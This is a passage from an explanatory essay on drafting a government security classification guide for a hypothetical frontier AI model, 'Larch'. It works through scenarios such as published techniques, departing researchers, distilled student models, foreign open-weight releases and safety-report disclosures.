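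| Remarks | Does not cover tests that the developer runs itself |
| Value | Secrecy keeps foreign intelligence services from learning how capable an unreleased model is |
| Damage | A foreign service could decide to steal Larch before its weights are fully secured |
| Unclassified | "Larch can carry out some multi-stage attacks on weakly defended networks without human help." |

### A university group publishes the same trick

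In March, four university researchers who have never had access to Larch post a paper that describes the trick listed in row 5. The paper meets that row's release condition, so Larch's engineers can use and discuss the trick as published. The researchers broke no rule, because the government never owned or controlled their work.

Row 5 doesn't settle whether the engineers may say that Larch uses the trick, because the guide lists only the method, not its use in Larch. A rival who had read the paper would want to know that the trick works at 10²⁶ operations, so a drafter could add a row that keeps Larch's use of it Secret for another six months. The guide also doesn't settle what happens if the paper explains the idea but omits a detail the trick needs to work on large models. An official would have to decide whether the paper gives "enough detail to repeat".

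Journals could hardly have prevented the publication. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* mentions that in 2002 the American Society for Microbiology began screening submissions to its journals for information people could misuse. An AI journal could do the same for obviously dangerous work, but its editors wouldn't know the trick was secret without seeing the guide. Many AI papers also appear online before an editor reads them.

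### A researcher who knows the recipe changes employer

A member of Larch's training team leaves for another US company. She takes no files, but she remembers the trick, the data proportions and dozens of failed experiments. Under rows 5 and 7, she may not tell her new colleagues about the trick or the proportions until the release conditions are met. Under row 3, she may build another mixture-of-experts model. Row 6 hardly matters here, because nobody can memorize tens of thousands of lines of code.

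The guide has no row for failed experiments, which may be what her new employer most wants to know about. If a colleague proposes one of them, she reveals something by objecting, but staying quiet may waste months of his time. A drafter could classify the records of failed experiments along with the pipeline and leave a researcher's general judgment unclassified. That would be fairer to her, but a remark like "I doubt that will work" could reflect either her general judgment or what she knows from those experiments.

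She also needs somebody to ask. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, authorized holders of classified information can formally challenge its status, and agencies may not retaliate against them for doing so in good faith. The agency should reply within 60 days. If it hasn't responded after 120 days, the challenger can go to an interagency appeals panel. The regulation defines a holder as someone who "has been granted access", which leaves it unclear whether she still counts after leaving. Even if she does, a reply that may take 60 days would come too late for a question she has to answer in a meeting.

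### A small student model reproduces one dangerous skill

An employee with access to Larch trains a model with 20 billion parameters on Larch's answers. The new model is poor at most tasks but finds flaws in hospital software nearly as well as Larch does. No row covers this case. Rows 1 and 2 don't apply because the new model shares no weights with Larch. Rows 10a and 10b cover one flaw, not the ability to find others.

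An official could fill the gap quickly, because the Department of Defense allows interim guidance by memorandum, in the same table format, as long as the official adds it to the guide within a year. The new row could classify as Secret "any model that a person with access to Larch trains on Larch's answers and that finds at least half of the flaws in a stated test set".

The student would still need protection before the official signed the memorandum. At the wartime research council described in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, whoever produced new information classified it provisionally, and the council's secretary made the final decision. An AI agency could copy this procedure, with a deadline of perhaps a week for the final decision. Without a deadline, engineers would have an incentive to mark things Secret and forget about them.

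Even with the new row, the guide would have no effect if an outside company trained a similar student after Larch's public launch. That company would have used an ordinary commercial service, and its model wouldn't be under government control. Larch's developer could still enforce its terms of service.

### A foreign open-weight model passes the threshold

In June, a foreign company publishes the weights of a model that completes the test attack in 53 of 100 attempts. That exceeds the 50 in row 1, so Larch's weights and the compressed copy are no longer classified, even though Larch scored 60. If the drafter chose entry B in row 4, the layer sizes are no longer classified either.

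A fixed number works better here than a condition such as "as often as Larch". Under that wording, a score of 53 successes would fall short, although two equally capable models would differ by seven or more successes about a third of the time. Announcing that a model had matched Larch would also reveal Larch's approximate score, which might still be Secret under row 9.

Rows 5, 6 and 7 still protect the training methods, but that protection may conflict with releasing the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. If Larch's developer published the file, outsiders might be able to work out part of the trick. The guide gives priority to neither the protection nor the release. Military agencies have to review declassified information separately before releasing it to the public. That review might catch the problem, but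 a private company's file would not ordinarily go through it.

Row 1 also measures only one harm. Larch's weights would lose their protection even if Larch were much better than the foreign model at designing pathogens. The drafter should have listed every harm that justified the secrecy, then required a downloadable model to match Larch on each one.

### A safety report needs a classified score

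Larch's developer is writing a safety report for hospitals and power companies before the launch, and wants to include the score of 60 in 100. Whether it can depends on row 9. Under entry A, the developer can print the number. Under entry B, it has to wait for the launch or the end of the 60 days, but it can use the unclassified statement immediately. A hospital that reads the statement knows to install its updates, but not whether Larch is slightly or much more dangerous than last year's models, which could affect how much it spends.

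The remark in row 9 excludes the developer's own tests from classification. If the developer repeated the government's simulated attack and succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, it could publish that result, which would reveal the classified one almost exactly. A drafter could limit the exclusion to tests that differ substantially from the government's, but someone would then have to judge whether a test differed enough.

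An entry like 9B assumes that someone at the company has the score, but under the real 2026 order on frontier models, a developer might not have it. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the National Security Agency will assess models whether or not their developers volunteer for the rest of the program, and that it might not tell the developers the results.

### Signs of a bad definition

An agency can test whether staff understand a guide by having ten engineers mark the same 50 documents and comparing the results. If five mark a document Secret and five mark it unclassified, the row that covers it is probably at fault. The think tank IAPS points out a similar weakness in the June order, which leaves the term "covered frontier model" undefined. The agency can fix the row by replacing the general term with an exact fact and listing a nearby fact that is unclassified. "Important techniques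 used in Larch" would be a bad entry because each engineer would have to decide which techniques were important. The National Archives warns that such broad entries essentially force staff to make original classification decisions, which they have no authority to make.

Another sign is that public facts stay marked as classified. Engineers might need permission to discuss a method that their competitors teach to new employees. Official rules require each guide to be reviewed only once every five years, which is much too slow for AI. The U.S. Army's *AR 380-5 Appendix G Security Classification Guide Preparation*, an older template, invites users to recommend changes when the state of the art advances or a marking proves impractical. But until someone decides, users have to apply the current level or the recommended one, whichever is higher, so a public fact stays marked for as long as the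 office takes to answer. An AI guide could correct this by letting a marking lapse if a user submits a public source for the classified fact and gets no answer within 30 days.

Harmful items that fall outside the guide are harder to notice, because nobody marks or reports them. An agency could search for them by asking a cleared team to plan as much damage as possible using only the information that the guide leaves unclassified. The team would probably think of the student model soon. The agency could then correct the guide by adding a narrow row, by memorandum if the matter is urgent. A general entry for "anything else that could cause serious harm" would leave engineers guessing again. If the item is outside government control, a new row can't cover it unless its owner agrees or Congress changes the law.

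The last problem shows up when a supplier or hospital hears about a danger weeks after cleared staff who can't act on it. A drafter can correct this by naming the recipient and setting a deadline in the row. In Larch's guide, the remarks for row 10a could require the agency to send the supplier a description of the flaw within 24 hours. For other rows, the drafter can show the unclassified statement to a hospital security manager without a clearance and ask what she would do differently after reading it. If she wouldn't change anything, the statement needs more detail, even if that means declassifying part of the finding.
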